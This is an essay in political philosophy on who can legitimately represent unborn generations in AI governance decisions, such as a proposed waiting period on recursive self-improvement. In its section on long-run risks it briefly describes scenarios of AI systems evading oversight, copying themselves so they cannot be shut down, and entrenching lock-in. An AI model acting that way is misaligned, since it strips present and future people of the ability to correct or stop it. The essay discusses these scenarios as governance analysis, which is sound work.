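# Who can legitimately represent future generations in the governance of long-run AI risk

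## Why people not yet born need someone to speak for them in AI decisions

Representing future generations means having someone speak in today's decisions for people who do not exist yet. Political theorists developed much of the idea with climate policy in mind, and a few countries have tried it through a public office or a parliamentary committee. Advanced AI raises the same problem, because some choices about it may bind or endanger people born long after those who made them have died. In public debate, "future generations" often includes today's children, but *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) and *Enfranchising the future* (Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey) use the term only for people not yet born. The distinction matters because a child can grow up, complain and vote, perhaps while there is still time to change the decision.

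On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, published a proposal that illustrates the problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law on the most capable AI systems and puts forward five principles. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this in small ways, for instance when a model writes code for filtering data. In the extreme case, a model would build its own successor, which would build the next, without humans intervening in the process or understanding it. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The delay is meant to give researchers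 time for safety tests and better security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment, for each new generation of models. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, calculates in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that if Anthropic is six generations away from the point where it can no longer halt the process, these waits postpone that point by 84 days in all. Amodei rejects a stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it. Whoever is right, the effects of choosing the wrong length of wait could last beyond the lifetimes of everyone who had a say in it.

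Few people have a say. Anthropic set the 14 days for itself. Congress would have to pass the longer period, and two of its members, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a rival bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Two months earlier, President Trump had unveiled a one-page voluntary accord on safety controls. Six technology executives signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Adult Americans can vote some of these people out of office. Foreigners and children cannot, but they can protest and write letters, and the American children will be able to vote before long. Somebody who will be born in 2090 can do none of this now. "The nonexistent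 has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," as the philosopher Hans Jonas put it, quoted in Caney's *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations* (2022).

### What representation normally requires

Most discussions start from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*, which defines representation as the "making present in some sense of something which is nevertheless not present literally". A parliament, for example, makes voters present when it passes a law, even though they are not in the chamber. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey explain that this involves other people attributing the representative's acts to the represented, so that when Congress passes a law, the American people have in a sense acted. Nobody attributes a guardian's decisions to the child, or an advocate's pleading to the client, in this way. A representative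 therefore needs some connection to the represented as well as goodwill towards them, and in ordinary politics that connection comes mostly from authorization and accountability.

Authorization is the act by which the represented appoint their representative. Voting is the familiar method, but some theorists defend choosing by lot. Accountability is the power of the represented, or of others in their place, to question, correct or remove the representative afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability. In one, the represented can punish a representative's bad conduct, typically at the next election. In the other, the representative explains what they did and why. Mansbridge adds that when a representative already wants what the represented want, careful selection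 can replace much of the later monitoring and punishment.

Unborn people can neither authorize a representative nor hold one accountable. They cannot vote or sign an appointment, and by the time they could object, the representative will have left office and very likely died, so they cannot threaten removal. A representative can still publish reasons and answer questions, but the questions must come from living people, whose interests may differ from those of the unborn. *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, reports the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that a self-declared spokesperson for the future could use the role to push a private agenda, since the people being misrepresented cannot contradict the spokesperson.

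The gap matters more because uncertainty about what future people will want makes it harder to compare the representative's conduct directly with their interests. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey point out that we know less about the interests of people further in the future, and that future people will disagree with one another, both within a generation and across generations.

### Which AI risks reach people not yet born

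Long-run AI risk covers three outcomes, the first of which is extinction. Häggström worries that a line of self-improving models could reach a point where its developer can no longer stop it, and then wipe out humanity while pursuing its own goals.

People might instead survive but permanently lose control of AI systems. For example, a model might copy itself onto computers around the world so that nobody could ever shut it down. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert assessment, such scenarios become possible if systems can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to switch them off. Experts differ widely on how likely this is.

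The remaining danger is a slow and lasting loss of human influence, which could happen without any machine rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how companies and states might replace people with AI in one function after another because the machines are more competitive, until the arrangements that kept institutions responsive to people stop working. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts such accounts with older, more familiar ones in which AI systems seize control rapidly, and criticises two of the gradual scenarios for what they leave out. The difference in speed matters for representation because a slow loss may never involve a single decision in which a representative could take part.

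Lock-in, a related idea, is the fixing of values, power or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. The term describes how long a state of affairs lasts, not how bad it is. The researcher Lukas Finnveden, in a definition collected in *What is Lock-In?*, calls a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a global government that uses AI to keep its constitution in force for an extremely long time, with no rival state left to compete with it. It also warns that AI could let people make commitments that neither they nor anyone else can revoke. Lock-in can do damage even if nobody intends harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that AI systems have already learned racist and sexist views from people, and that a society that builds such systems deep into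 its institutions may lock in the flaws of its present values along with the merits.

### Two grounds for including them

The literature gives two reasons to represent people who do not yet exist, one based on justice and one on democracy, and they lead to different requirements.

The argument from justice holds that living people have duties to those who come later, and that present institutions are bad at honouring them. Politicians answer to current voters and interest groups, so they have little reason to impose a burden now for a benefit in eighty years. A representative of future people would counter that bias towards the present and so prevent harm. As Zwarthoed stresses, representation is only a tool on this view. If it fails to protect future people, or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, one should drop it. A waiting period that kept later generations safe would satisfy the argument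 even if nobody had spoken for them when Congress wrote it.

The argument from democracy sets a stricter standard for Congress. It rests on the all-affected principle, which the political theorist Robert Goodin formulated in 2007 and which holds that everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect should have a right to take part in making it. If a rule on self-improving AI affects people in 2090, a procedure that leaves them out is defective even if the result suits them. Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats the principle as one about who holds political power, rather than a moral guideline that tells powerful people whom to consider. On that reading, an executive who sets a waiting period does not include future people in the decision just by thinking hard about them.

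One difficulty with the principle is that future people may vastly outnumber the living, so giving each of them a vote would let them decide everything. Some theorists would therefore limit what the living may do, for instance by a veto, instead of enlarging the electorate. The meaning of "affect" is also disputed. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whose argument Zwarthoed reports, distinguishes causal effects from legal ones. Today's decisions clearly have causal effects on later people, but Beckman argues that they do not bind those people in law, because each generation has the authority to change the laws it inherits. His argument works well enough for ordinary statutes but poorly where lock-in is the danger, because later generations may then have lost the power to change what they inherit.

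Both arguments face an older problem. Large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so a person living under the results of a bad policy might never have existed without it, and it is unclear whether the policy harmed them. Iñigo González-Ricoy writes in the Blog of the APA that most philosophers think this problem can be overcome, for example by assigning rights to future people as a class rather than to particular individuals. Extinction makes the problem even harder, because no later person would exist to suffer the loss.

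### From institutions to representatives

Someone who accepts either ground still has to judge the actual arrangements on offer. The political philosopher Simon Caney proposed four criteria for doing so:

- Effectiveness: does the arrangement reduce the harm that short-term thinking does? Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, compares each proposal both with doing nothing and with its rivals, so a partial remedy can still count as a good one.
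- Moral legitimacy: does it respect justice? An arrangement may fail by placing unfair burdens on people now alive, or by overriding the democratic procedures that should normally apply.
- Political sustainability: will it stay in operation? Israel created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and abolished it in 2006.
- Political accessibility: is there a realistic route from the present situation to the arrangement?

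The criteria can pull apart. Caney notes that a constitutional amendment in the United States is hard to undo, which makes it sustainable, and hard to pass, which makes it inaccessible. Nor does durability count for anything in an institution that is ineffective or unjust. (His 2022 essay uses a somewhat different list, with political legitimacy and justice among the living as separate items.)

The question of who should represent future generations is mainly one of moral legitimacy. Byskov and Hyams (2022) treat it this way in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, using the term more narrowly than Caney does. They mean the standing that makes it right for a particular person or group to speak and act for others, which a candidate may lack despite being popular and getting results. They expect legitimacy and effectiveness to favour many of the same people, but whether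 an institution has enough power or public support is a separate question. Their essay covers only climate planning, and it concludes that communities already suffering from climate change make the best representatives. AI may not have an equivalent group, and anyone applying their criteria to AI needs to re-examine them at every point.

Three kinds of candidate stand out for representing future people in AI decisions, though no unborn person has authorised any of them. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. An affected public is a group of living people whose lives AI already changes or will change, such as workers whose jobs it takes over. Advocacy bodies are self-appointed non-governmental organisations that promote the interests of future people.

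Choosing a representative for future generations takes several steps, and doing them in order saves work. The first is to settle whether a decision needs such a representative at all, since many decisions about AI will have little effect in fifty years. If it does, some standard must replace the consent that future people cannot give. Byskov and Hyams propose hypothetical acceptance, the test of whether we could reasonably expect future people to approve of the representation if they were able to. That standard is too loose to apply directly, so the next step is to examine each candidate's knowledge, experience and motives. Only then does it make sense to compare institutes, publics and advocates, or to divide seats and powers among them.

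## Deciding whether a decision calls for a representative at all

Anyone who wants to appoint a representative of future generations should first ask whether the decision needs one. Several philosophers who care a good deal about future people think that few decisions do, or that nobody could do the job as described. Much of their case concerns democratic legitimacy, which a law has when the people subject to it had a say in making it. This kind of legitimacy belongs to decisions and is separate from the moral legitimacy of a particular representative.

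### The sceptics' case

Axel Gosseries, a philosopher at the University of Louvain, argues that no procedure available today can give future people a say, because people who do not exist yet cannot vote or deliberate. Weinbrenner (2024), in *Axel Gosseries*, a review of his 2023 book *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, reports that Gosseries considers representation as a solution and rejects it. On this view, the living can at best be "benevolent dictators toward the future". Gosseries calls present policies "a-legitimate" towards the future, a weaker charge than "illegitimate", and concludes that nobody should cite legitimacy towards future people as a reason in favour of a policy.

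On one common view, a democracy owes a say only to those it rules, so the case for representing future people is weaker if present decisions do not rule them. In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries (2021) argues that the living can leave rules to distant generations but cannot rule them, because ruling means both prescribing and enforcing. He compares time with space. France can apply its criminal law to a French citizen who commits a crime abroad, because the offender may come home or own something in France that the state can seize. But lawbreakers in 2115 cannot travel back to face today's courts, and today's police will be dead. Gosseries imagines a current Armenian law that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If Armenians repealed it in 2114, nobody from the present could stop them.

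Most AI legislation fits this description. If Congress passed the bill by Casar and Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, a later Congress could still repeal it.

Gosseries does not think this excuses the living. Destroying an island keeps later people off it far more surely than a law against landing there, yet only the law counts as a rule. He also finds it odd to demand democratic legitimacy for a decision on the colour of future ice creams but not for one that could end humankind. He concludes that effects as large as lock-in and extinction would call for a procedure that involved future people, if such a procedure were possible.

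AI also casts doubt on his premise that the enforcers die. In the lock-in scenario where AI keeps a constitution in force, the AI would outlive its makers and coexist with the people subject to the rules, so the dead would rule the living in something close to Gosseries's own sense. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) mentions a related scenario in which a very powerful AI system keeps its original goals for a very long time. This may never happen, but a general argument about statutes does not cover such cases.

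In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) disagrees with Gosseries's book on two points, which have opposite implications for anyone hoping to appoint a representative. On one point, Beckman doubts that democratic legitimacy always requires authorization, because a claim to represent people can sometimes meet democratic standards even if those people never appointed anyone. A campaigner who speaks for prisoners who cannot vote might be an example. If Beckman is right, the fact that people born in 2090 cannot appoint a representative does not rule out every candidate.

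The other point is about what it means to govern. As Beckman reads the book, Gosseries now holds that today's decisions govern future people because they impose burdens on them. Beckman replies that imposing burdens is neither sufficient nor necessary for governing. For example, a factory that pollutes a river burdens the town downstream without governing it, while a law that only hands out benefits governs the recipients without burdening them. Beckman proposes de facto authority as a better test. Roughly, a body has this authority when it claims the right to direct people and they mostly comply. Beckman thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have such authority over another, so a spokesperson for the unborn might be democratically acceptable but is not democratically required.

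Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, points out that citizens of a democracy can create and amend a constitution as well as take part in decisions. A proxy may be able to take part in today's decisions on behalf of unborn people, but no proxy can give them either of those constitutional powers. Beckman concludes that justice should guide long-term decisions instead of democratic legitimacy. Gosseries (2024) reaches nearly the same conclusion in *What is Intergenerational Justice?*, a short summary of his book. He writes that the living cannot claim to act democratically towards people they will never meet, but can still aim to treat them justly.

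The sceptics are probably right that appointing a commissioner for the future does not give future people a share in a decision about AI, and nobody should claim that it does. This weakens the democratic case for representing them, so the appointment has to be justified on the ground that decisions are more just when someone speaks for future people.

### How serious the threat should be

A spokesperson could also make decisions worse by pushing a private agenda, a risk that worries the philosopher Anja Karnein. Such agendas are easy to disguise in debates about AI. A company that wants to build faster can say that people in 2090 will need the cures AI could bring, and a campaigner who wants the company to stop can say that they will need a habitable world. Either may be sincere, but we can't check their claims with people in 2090.

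In *What's wrong with the presentist bias?* (2023), Karnein argues that democracies do no wrong merely by leaving future generations out of most decisions. They do wrong when they dominate later people by subjecting them to their will. She thinks present institutions should include future people only on issues that may be "purpose-determining", where those people would have to spend a substantial part of their energies on problems their predecessors caused. Releasing AI systems that a later generation had to devote itself to containing would be such an issue, but leaving it some clumsy rules on chatbots would not.

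The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks Karnein's threshold is too high. *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (Gardiner 2022) describes a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving economy, good infrastructure and a healthy environment. It could maintain all this with very little sacrifice, but runs everything down for its own consumption and leisure because it cannot be bothered to do otherwise. It stops just short of Karnein's threshold, leaving its successors much poorer and in a dirtier country, but able to scrape by and still have some time for projects of their own. Gardiner finds this outrageous and expects most readers to agree.

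A generation might let AI systems take over medicine, engineering and law because they were cheaper, and stop training people in those fields. Its grandchildren could live comfortably but have far fewer choices about how to live.

Gardiner's example shows that people can treat their successors unjustly without dominating them. But it does not clearly refute Karnein, because the squanderers say they owe future people nothing beyond the threshold, whereas her threshold concerns when to include future people in decisions. Someone could think squandering unjust and still prefer to prevent it by other means, such as a legal duty to maintain infrastructure. Her threshold also varies in wording. In the version Gardiner quotes, it is met only if future people would have to spend most of their creative energies, permanently, on avoiding disaster. The 2023 article sets a lower bar, "a substantial amount",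 which some squandering might meet.

Gardiner's other objection is harder to answer. Karnein thinks it is fairly clear which policies threaten permanent devastation, so institutions with specific goals should be enough. Gardiner points out that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and that research on risks to human survival started late. Somebody has to look for dangers before anyone can sort them by severity. Karnein's confidence looks misplaced for AI, since experts disagree widely about whether and how people could lose control of it.

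That is still not an open-ended mandate to speak for the future, which Karnein fears would lose focus and crowd out the genuine interests of living citizens. Gardiner replies that every institution risks bias, that checks and transparency reduce the risk, and that the living can always overturn an arrangement that treats them badly, while the unborn cannot. He wants a global constitutional convention to design permanent institutions with a broad remit. For a single decision about AI, a sensible middle course is to search broadly for threats but grant only a narrow right to speak for future people.

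### Protecting the power to decide

In *Representing future generations* (2010), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a way to define the narrow scope. He accepts that the living cannot know what people a century from now will want, perhaps not even whether they will want national parks. But whatever those people want, they will need a way to decide on it together. Thompson therefore argues that the living should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave future citizens able to exercise competent control over their own collective decisions. A traditional trustee would have to judge the whole range of other people's interests, but Thompson's trustee protects only the democratic process and so need not guess at anyone's preferences.

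Thompson gives a weaker and a stronger version of the principle. The weaker version requires each generation to leave the next at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as it has itself. He models it on John Locke's condition that people who take land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. The stronger version requires the living to maximise future people's control without reducing their own. It suits anyone who thinks citizens today have too little control, but Thompson concedes that it may be too demanding for earlier generations.

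Both versions allow some constraints on later majorities. A majority acting on impulse or bad information is not in competent control, so rules that give people time to think can be part of the inheritance. The principle also does not favour a particular kind of democracy. Future citizens might want proportional representation or more referendums, and the trustees should leave them free to switch.

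The idea applies unusually well to AI, because two of the dangers, permanent loss of control and lock-in, are losses of the capacity that Thompson wants to protect. A trustee examining a plan to let AI systems run a tax authority would ask whether citizens in 2080 could still change the tax code, and whether anyone would understand the system well enough to make the change. The trustee's role would not include judging what the tax rates should be in 2080.

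But trusteeship is not a complete account of what the living owe the future. A generation could leave behind a flawless parliament and an exhausted economy, so Gardiner's squanderers might pass Thompson's test. Thompson also assumes that future people will have a democratic state, which doesn't help those whose ancestors never had one. Trusteeship works better as a job description for a spokesperson, because it gives them something definite to defend and little room to invent future people's wishes.

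### People whose existence depends on the decision

Thompson considers it an advantage that trusteeship refers to no particular individuals, since large policies change who will be born. This creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem, which Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries’s What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, explains with a case from Derek Parfit. A community chooses between two energy policies, both safe for at least two centuries. The risky one makes life somewhat better during that time and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. On the standard account, an action harms you only if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. The victims would never have been born under the safe policy. So the risky policy does not harm them, and if wronging people requires harming them, it does not wrong them either.

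The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö uses this to attack representation directly. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, he observes that hardly anyone alive several generations after a major political decision would have existed had it gone the other way. If a decision does not make future people better or worse off, it does not affect them in the ordinary sense, and the all-affected principle gives them no claim to take part in it. Critics have replied that people living near badly stored nuclear waste would share an interest in safe storage, whoever they turned out to be. Tännsjö denies this because each of them, if their life is worth living, has reason to be glad of the careless storage, without which they would not exist. He doubts that a group can have a common interest that none of its members has. He still considers careless storage wrong,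 but holds that the explanation must not appeal to the interests of future people.

Suppose a government can hand its courts over to AI systems quickly or slowly. Under the fast policy, people are richer for a century, but by 2200 nobody can change how the courts work, because no human lawyers remain and the systems cannot safely be switched off. The slow policy reduces growth somewhat, but trained lawyers remain and the systems can still be switched off safely. Whichever policy the government picks, nearly everyone alive in 2200 would not have been born under the other one.

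A representative who argued that the people of 2200 would be better off under the slow policy would be treating two populations as one, because different people would be born under each policy. Reporting their preferences would be no easier, since people born under the fast policy may be glad that the government chose it. But the representative can coherently say that whoever lives in 2200 should be able to change how their courts work, because this claim doesn't depend on which people are born. Similarly, an architect can insist on fire escapes without knowing who will rent the flats, even though a different building would have attracted different tenants.

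Philosophers disagree about what makes such a claim valid. One proposal is that a policy harms people when it leaves them below some absolute minimum, whatever the alternative was. If people who cannot change their own courts are below the minimum, the fast policy harms the people of 2200. Gosseries objects that this cannot explain injustice above the minimum, for instance when a government could make everybody very well off but chooses a policy that leaves them only moderately so. He prefers to separate justice from harm, so that the living can act unjustly towards future people without harming any of them. Unruh replies that a minimum can be used to measure benefits as well as harms, which might account for Gosseries's case. Unruh also objects to separating justice from harm. If harming people still matters morally, the separation makes duties to distant people weaker than duties to the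 living, and that might even justify giving distant people's welfare less weight.

Anca Gheaus and Tim Meijers, in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025), rely more on the overlap between generations. People who choose now will share the world with their children and grandchildren, and can still adjust what they do once those particular people exist. The claim about the courts fits this approach too, as long as each generation owes the next one working controls. A representative can therefore press the claim without settling which theory is correct, a question philosophers are unlikely to settle soon.

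### When the constituency may never exist

Extinction is a harder problem for a representative than non-identity, because it leaves nobody to represent. If a representative argues successfully against a reckless AI project, the people represented will come to exist, but if the argument fails and everyone dies, there will be nobody whom the failure let down. Tännsjö imagines a choice among a future with no people, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. He says that no future person will be inclined to protest on their own behalf, whichever future comes about.

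A representative would be unwise to argue that people who might have lived have an interest in being born. Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for every person now alive. If each of them had a claim to exist, no wish of the living could outweigh their claims, and the living would have to have as many children as possible.

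Thompson suggests that in such cases, something like the value of future human flourishing needs defending. He adds that political representation assumes identifiable constituents, so it fits such an abstract value badly. Some philosophers would also reject the value. According to Schmidt and Barrett, on some views in population ethics, extinction is neutral or even good, apart from its effects on people living today. Someone who speaks against extinction for the sake of future flourishing is therefore defending a contested moral view. That is respectable, but it does not require being appointed as anyone's representative.

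Most living people do not want AI to kill them, so they can oppose extinction on their own behalf. But self-interest may not make them cautious enough. An ageing electorate might accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a good chance of curing dementia in time to benefit. A legal limit on how much risk a developer may take would address this problem more directly than a spokesperson for people who may never be born.

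A representative of future generations has the least distinctive contribution to make on extinction, even though it is the gravest outcome. They can contribute much more on lock-in and loss of control, where later people exist but others have already made their decisions for them.

### A screen for AI decisions

Three questions can sort decisions that need a representative from those that do not:

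1. Is the effect irreversible?
2. Does it take decisions out of future people's hands?
3. Would a fixed rule protect them better than a spokesperson?

A decision calls for a representative if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no, in that order. The test for irreversibility needs to be strict. Gosseries notes that inherited rules can be "sticky", meaning that they are hard to change even though the living could change them if enough of them agreed. Most old laws are sticky in this sense, so if stickiness counted as irreversibility, far too many decisions would call for a representative. The test also asks whether a decision constrains future people, because many irreversible acts leave them as free as before. For example, a company that permanently deletes an outdated model does not reduce anyone's ability to govern themselves in 2100.

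Advocates of new offices tend to skip the question about fixed rules. On March 24, 2021, the German Constitutional Court ruled on a climate law whose emission limits up to 2030 were so generous that they would have left drastic cuts for later. The court held that this violated the complainants' fundamental rights by jeopardizing their future freedom. Nobody had to be appointed to speak for the unborn, because people already alive brought the case and the court relied on rights and a duty of climate action already in the constitution. A rule of this kind doesn't depend on a representative who might have a career to advance or a private agenda, which answers much of Karnein's worry.

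Rules also have faults. Rule-makers can only provide for dangers they know about, and Gardiner's ozone example shows that this knowledge can depend heavily on luck. A later legislature may repeal a rule, but making it impossible to repeal is a form of lock-in. Rules work best where people of almost any outlook would want the same protection, such as keeping the ability to change their minds. A representative is more useful where someone must keep weighing trade-offs as new evidence comes in.

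The first example is a city council that wants to sign a three-year contract for a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. The chatbot may give bad advice, and the tenants who get it deserve a hearing. But the council can cancel the contract, and its successors can choose another system or go back to clerks, so the decision fails the screen at the first question. However, a slow loss of human influence could consist of thousands of contracts like this, each of them harmless. The screen should then apply to the national plan to replace caseworkers with AI, if there is one, and not to each purchase.

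A proposal to have AI systems enforce a country's constitution forever, with no procedure for amending it, is irreversible by design and takes a great many decisions away from later people. Even so, a fixed rule protects them better than a spokesperson would. The rule could forbid giving an AI system any power that living people cannot revoke, and make every grant of power to an AI system lapse unless the legislature renews it. Nobody would need to know what people in 2200 think about monarchy or property to apply this rule. A spokesperson might agree to the constitution on their behalf because he or she personally likes it.

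The waiting period that Amodei proposes for self-improving AI does call for a representative of future generations, though in a narrow role. If the wait is too short, people may lose the ability to halt the process, and those born afterwards would never get it back. A fixed rule can set a minimum wait but not the right length for a model that nobody has built yet, so much depends on the agency with the power to extend it. For each extension, the agency would have to weigh a delay in benefits to living people against a risk that falls largely on later ones. Companies will send lawyers to argue for the shorter wait, and patients hoping for new drugs may well support them. The representative should press the agency on whether people decades from now could still stop or change what the new model helps to build, and leave the living to argue about how soon they should get their medicines.

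## Choosing a standard of legitimacy when nobody can consent

Suppose Congress creates the agency that Amodei wants and reserves one board seat for someone to represent people living decades from now. Three people apply: a scientist who tests models at a government safety institute, a translator who lost her work to AI, and the head of a charity that campaigns for future people. None of them can be elected by the people of 2090, so whoever makes the appointment needs a standard other than consent.

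Political theorists offer four standards of legitimacy: surrogate representation, audience recognition, indicative representation and hypothetical acceptance. Only hypothetical acceptance, as Byskov and Hyams state it, was designed for unborn people. The others began as accounts of how someone can represent living people without the usual election, and later writers extended them to future generations.

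### Surrogates, audiences and indicators

An openly gay member of a legislature may speak for gay people across the country, although only one district elected him. Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this surrogate representation. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey extend the idea to people living at other times. A surrogate for future people would need to share traits with them, or to have publicly supported policies they would see as serving their interests. The translator might qualify because of what she has lived through, and the charity because of its record. The standard is most convincing where ordinary politics overlooks a group and the surrogate knows the group's situation firsthand.

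The gay legislator has voters of his own who can remove him, whereas the translator would have none. Mansbridge accepts that surrogates fail the accountability tests for ordinary elected representatives, and proposes judging them by how well the whole system of representation works. By that standard, the selectors should care less about whether one surrogate resembles people in 2090 than about whether the board hears a good range of views.

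In *Representing the Future*, Campos (2020) doubts that surrogates represent anyone. A school council that includes teachers, parents and pupils can be representative of them without representing the school to outsiders. This is partly a dispute about a word, but Campos's distinction matters for the agency's seat because being like someone does not give you a duty to act for them. The law would have to impose that duty on the translator.

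Under Andrew Rehfeld's standard, audience recognition, a person represents a group if the audience they address judges that they stand in for the group for a particular purpose, whether or not they resemble its members. Courts are the best example of such an audience. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children, acting through their parents, sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. In 2015 a Dutch court let the Urgenda Foundation bring a climate case partly because its statutes committed it to a more sustainable society, which the court read as covering later generations.

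An audience needs a rule for deciding whom to recognise. Governments, for example, often treat whoever controls another state's army as that state's representative. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey report that Rehfeld lets the audience pick any rule it thinks appropriate, while Karnein and others insist that the rule must respect some norms about how representatives should relate to the people they represent. The critics are right if the aim is moral legitimacy, because an AI company could meet Rehfeld's condition by setting up an advisory board and inviting a friendly professor to be its "voice of the future". The philosopher Wendy Salkin (whose 2024 account is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) allows that an audience can even turn people into informal representatives without their knowledge or against their will, but she adds that this is not authorization. Recognition explains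 how a person gains influence as a representative, but leaves open whether they should have it.

Indicative representation comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. An indicative representative is a person or body whose decisions indicate how the represented would decide in comparable conditions, without taking instructions from them. Nobody tells jurors what the public wants, for example, but their verdict is some evidence of what other citizens would conclude after hearing the same witnesses. Indicative representation seems well suited to the unborn because it does not require the represented to express a will.

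Pettit's conditions, as Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey set them out, require the representative to have a well-defined task, clear benchmarks and outside scrutiny. Elected politicians must not be able to pressure it, and its members need both expertise and a motive to do the job properly. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey doubt that Israel's former commissioner met these conditions, since the office's remit covered every policy area except defence and foreign affairs. The commissioner's independence was also fragile, because the parliament that created the office had the power to close it and later did so.

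A jury is indicative largely because its members come from the community they stand in for. AI experts today may know what a model can do, but they are not drawn from the people of 2090, so their views give much less indication of how those people would weigh a medical breakthrough against a small risk of losing control of AI. Smith, in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, lists whether a single office can adequately represent future people among the main challenges to such offices. Pettit also assumes that the represented broadly accept the criteria by which the representative decides. Unborn people can accept those criteria only hypothetically, so his standard depends on the one that Byskov and Hyams defend.

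### From a claim that people can reject to one they would accept

Byskov and Hyams start from the political theorist Michael Saward's view, set out in *The Representative Claim* (2006), that representation is a claim somebody makes. In Saward's account, a politician tells people what they are like, then presents himself as the right person to speak for people like that. His example is Michael Howard, the Conservative leader in the 2005 British election, who portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration. Many of them did not see themselves that way, or at least did not vote as if they did.

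On Saward's account, people can always answer a claim to represent them with "who are you to tell me what I want?" The older view he attacks treats representation mostly as passing on information about a group, as if its interests were already known, which leaves the group little room to complain that the information is wrong. Saward also warns that claims can silence the people they describe, when the speaker in effect takes over their voice. Byskov and Hyams derive from his account an "acceptance criterion", under which a claim to represent a group succeeds only if its members accept the claimant as acting for them.

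Byskov and Hyams endorse actual acceptance as the criterion for ordinary politics, but nobody born in 2090 can accept or reject a claim that someone makes today. They prefer to weaken the criterion where actual acceptance is impossible, rather than conclude that nobody can legitimately represent future generations. Saward himself allows for hypothetical consent. Under Byskov and Hyams's full definition of hypothetical acceptance, a representative must be both willing and able to represent future people's interests in a way that we could expect those people to approve of.

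One reason they give is that a hypothetical criterion is better than none. That is true but a weak reason, since Pettit's and Mansbridge's standards are also better than none. Their main reason is an analogy with medicine. When a patient is unconscious, a close relative may consent to treatment for her, but he has to ask what she would have agreed to.

The analogy partly supports Byskov and Hyams, because it shows that we already accept hypothetical consent in place of actual consent when much is at stake. But the relative knows the patient. If she refused blood transfusions all her life on religious grounds, he has clear evidence of what she would want. People in 2090 have no past opinions, so their position is closer to that of a newborn baby, for whom doctors and parents can only ask what would be best. The medical rule also mainly governs how a proxy should decide, whereas Byskov and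 Hyams want to know who the proxy should be. Applying the rule to their question takes a further step, though a reasonable one, since people who care how someone decides for them will also care who that person is.

All three applicants for the agency's seat could claim that future people would approve of them, and these claims would be hard to disprove. Byskov and Hyams therefore ask what would make such approval reasonable to expect. They arrive at two tests, which roughly match "able" and "willing" in their definition.

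The similarity test concerns a representative's ability. People would want someone who understands their situation, including how it feels. Advisers can explain the science, but they can't as easily give a representative the understanding that comes from living through something. For climate planning, Byskov and Hyams conclude that a legitimate representative must, to a reasonable degree, have lived with the harmful effects of climate change or with hazards it is likely to worsen.

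Under the motivation test, future people would want a representative who is motivated enough to represent them fairly in competition with the living, who have votes and money. Candidates can fake concern to gain status or power, so Byskov and Hyams would look for people whose experiences make real concern likely. They reason that shared experience tends to produce empathy, and that empathy tends to produce help. As they apply them, the two tests select much the same people.

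Hypothetical acceptance can be applied to AI because nothing in it is specific to the climate, but the tests are harder to transfer. People living through drought and flooding already experience some of what later generations will face, while it is far from obvious that someone who loses a translation job experiences anything like a permanent loss of control. Byskov and Hyams anticipate such differences in principle, saying that their argument gives a reason to choose representatives issue by issue. A good spokesperson for future victims of flooding therefore need not be a good one for people who will live under AI systems.

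### Does hypothetical approval add anything?

A neighbour who pays a roofer with your money while you are away may say you would have agreed. If the roof was leaking and the price was fair, those facts justify the payment, and your hypothetical agreement seems to add nothing. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection against John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin thought Rawls was really arguing that the principles were fair and sensible.

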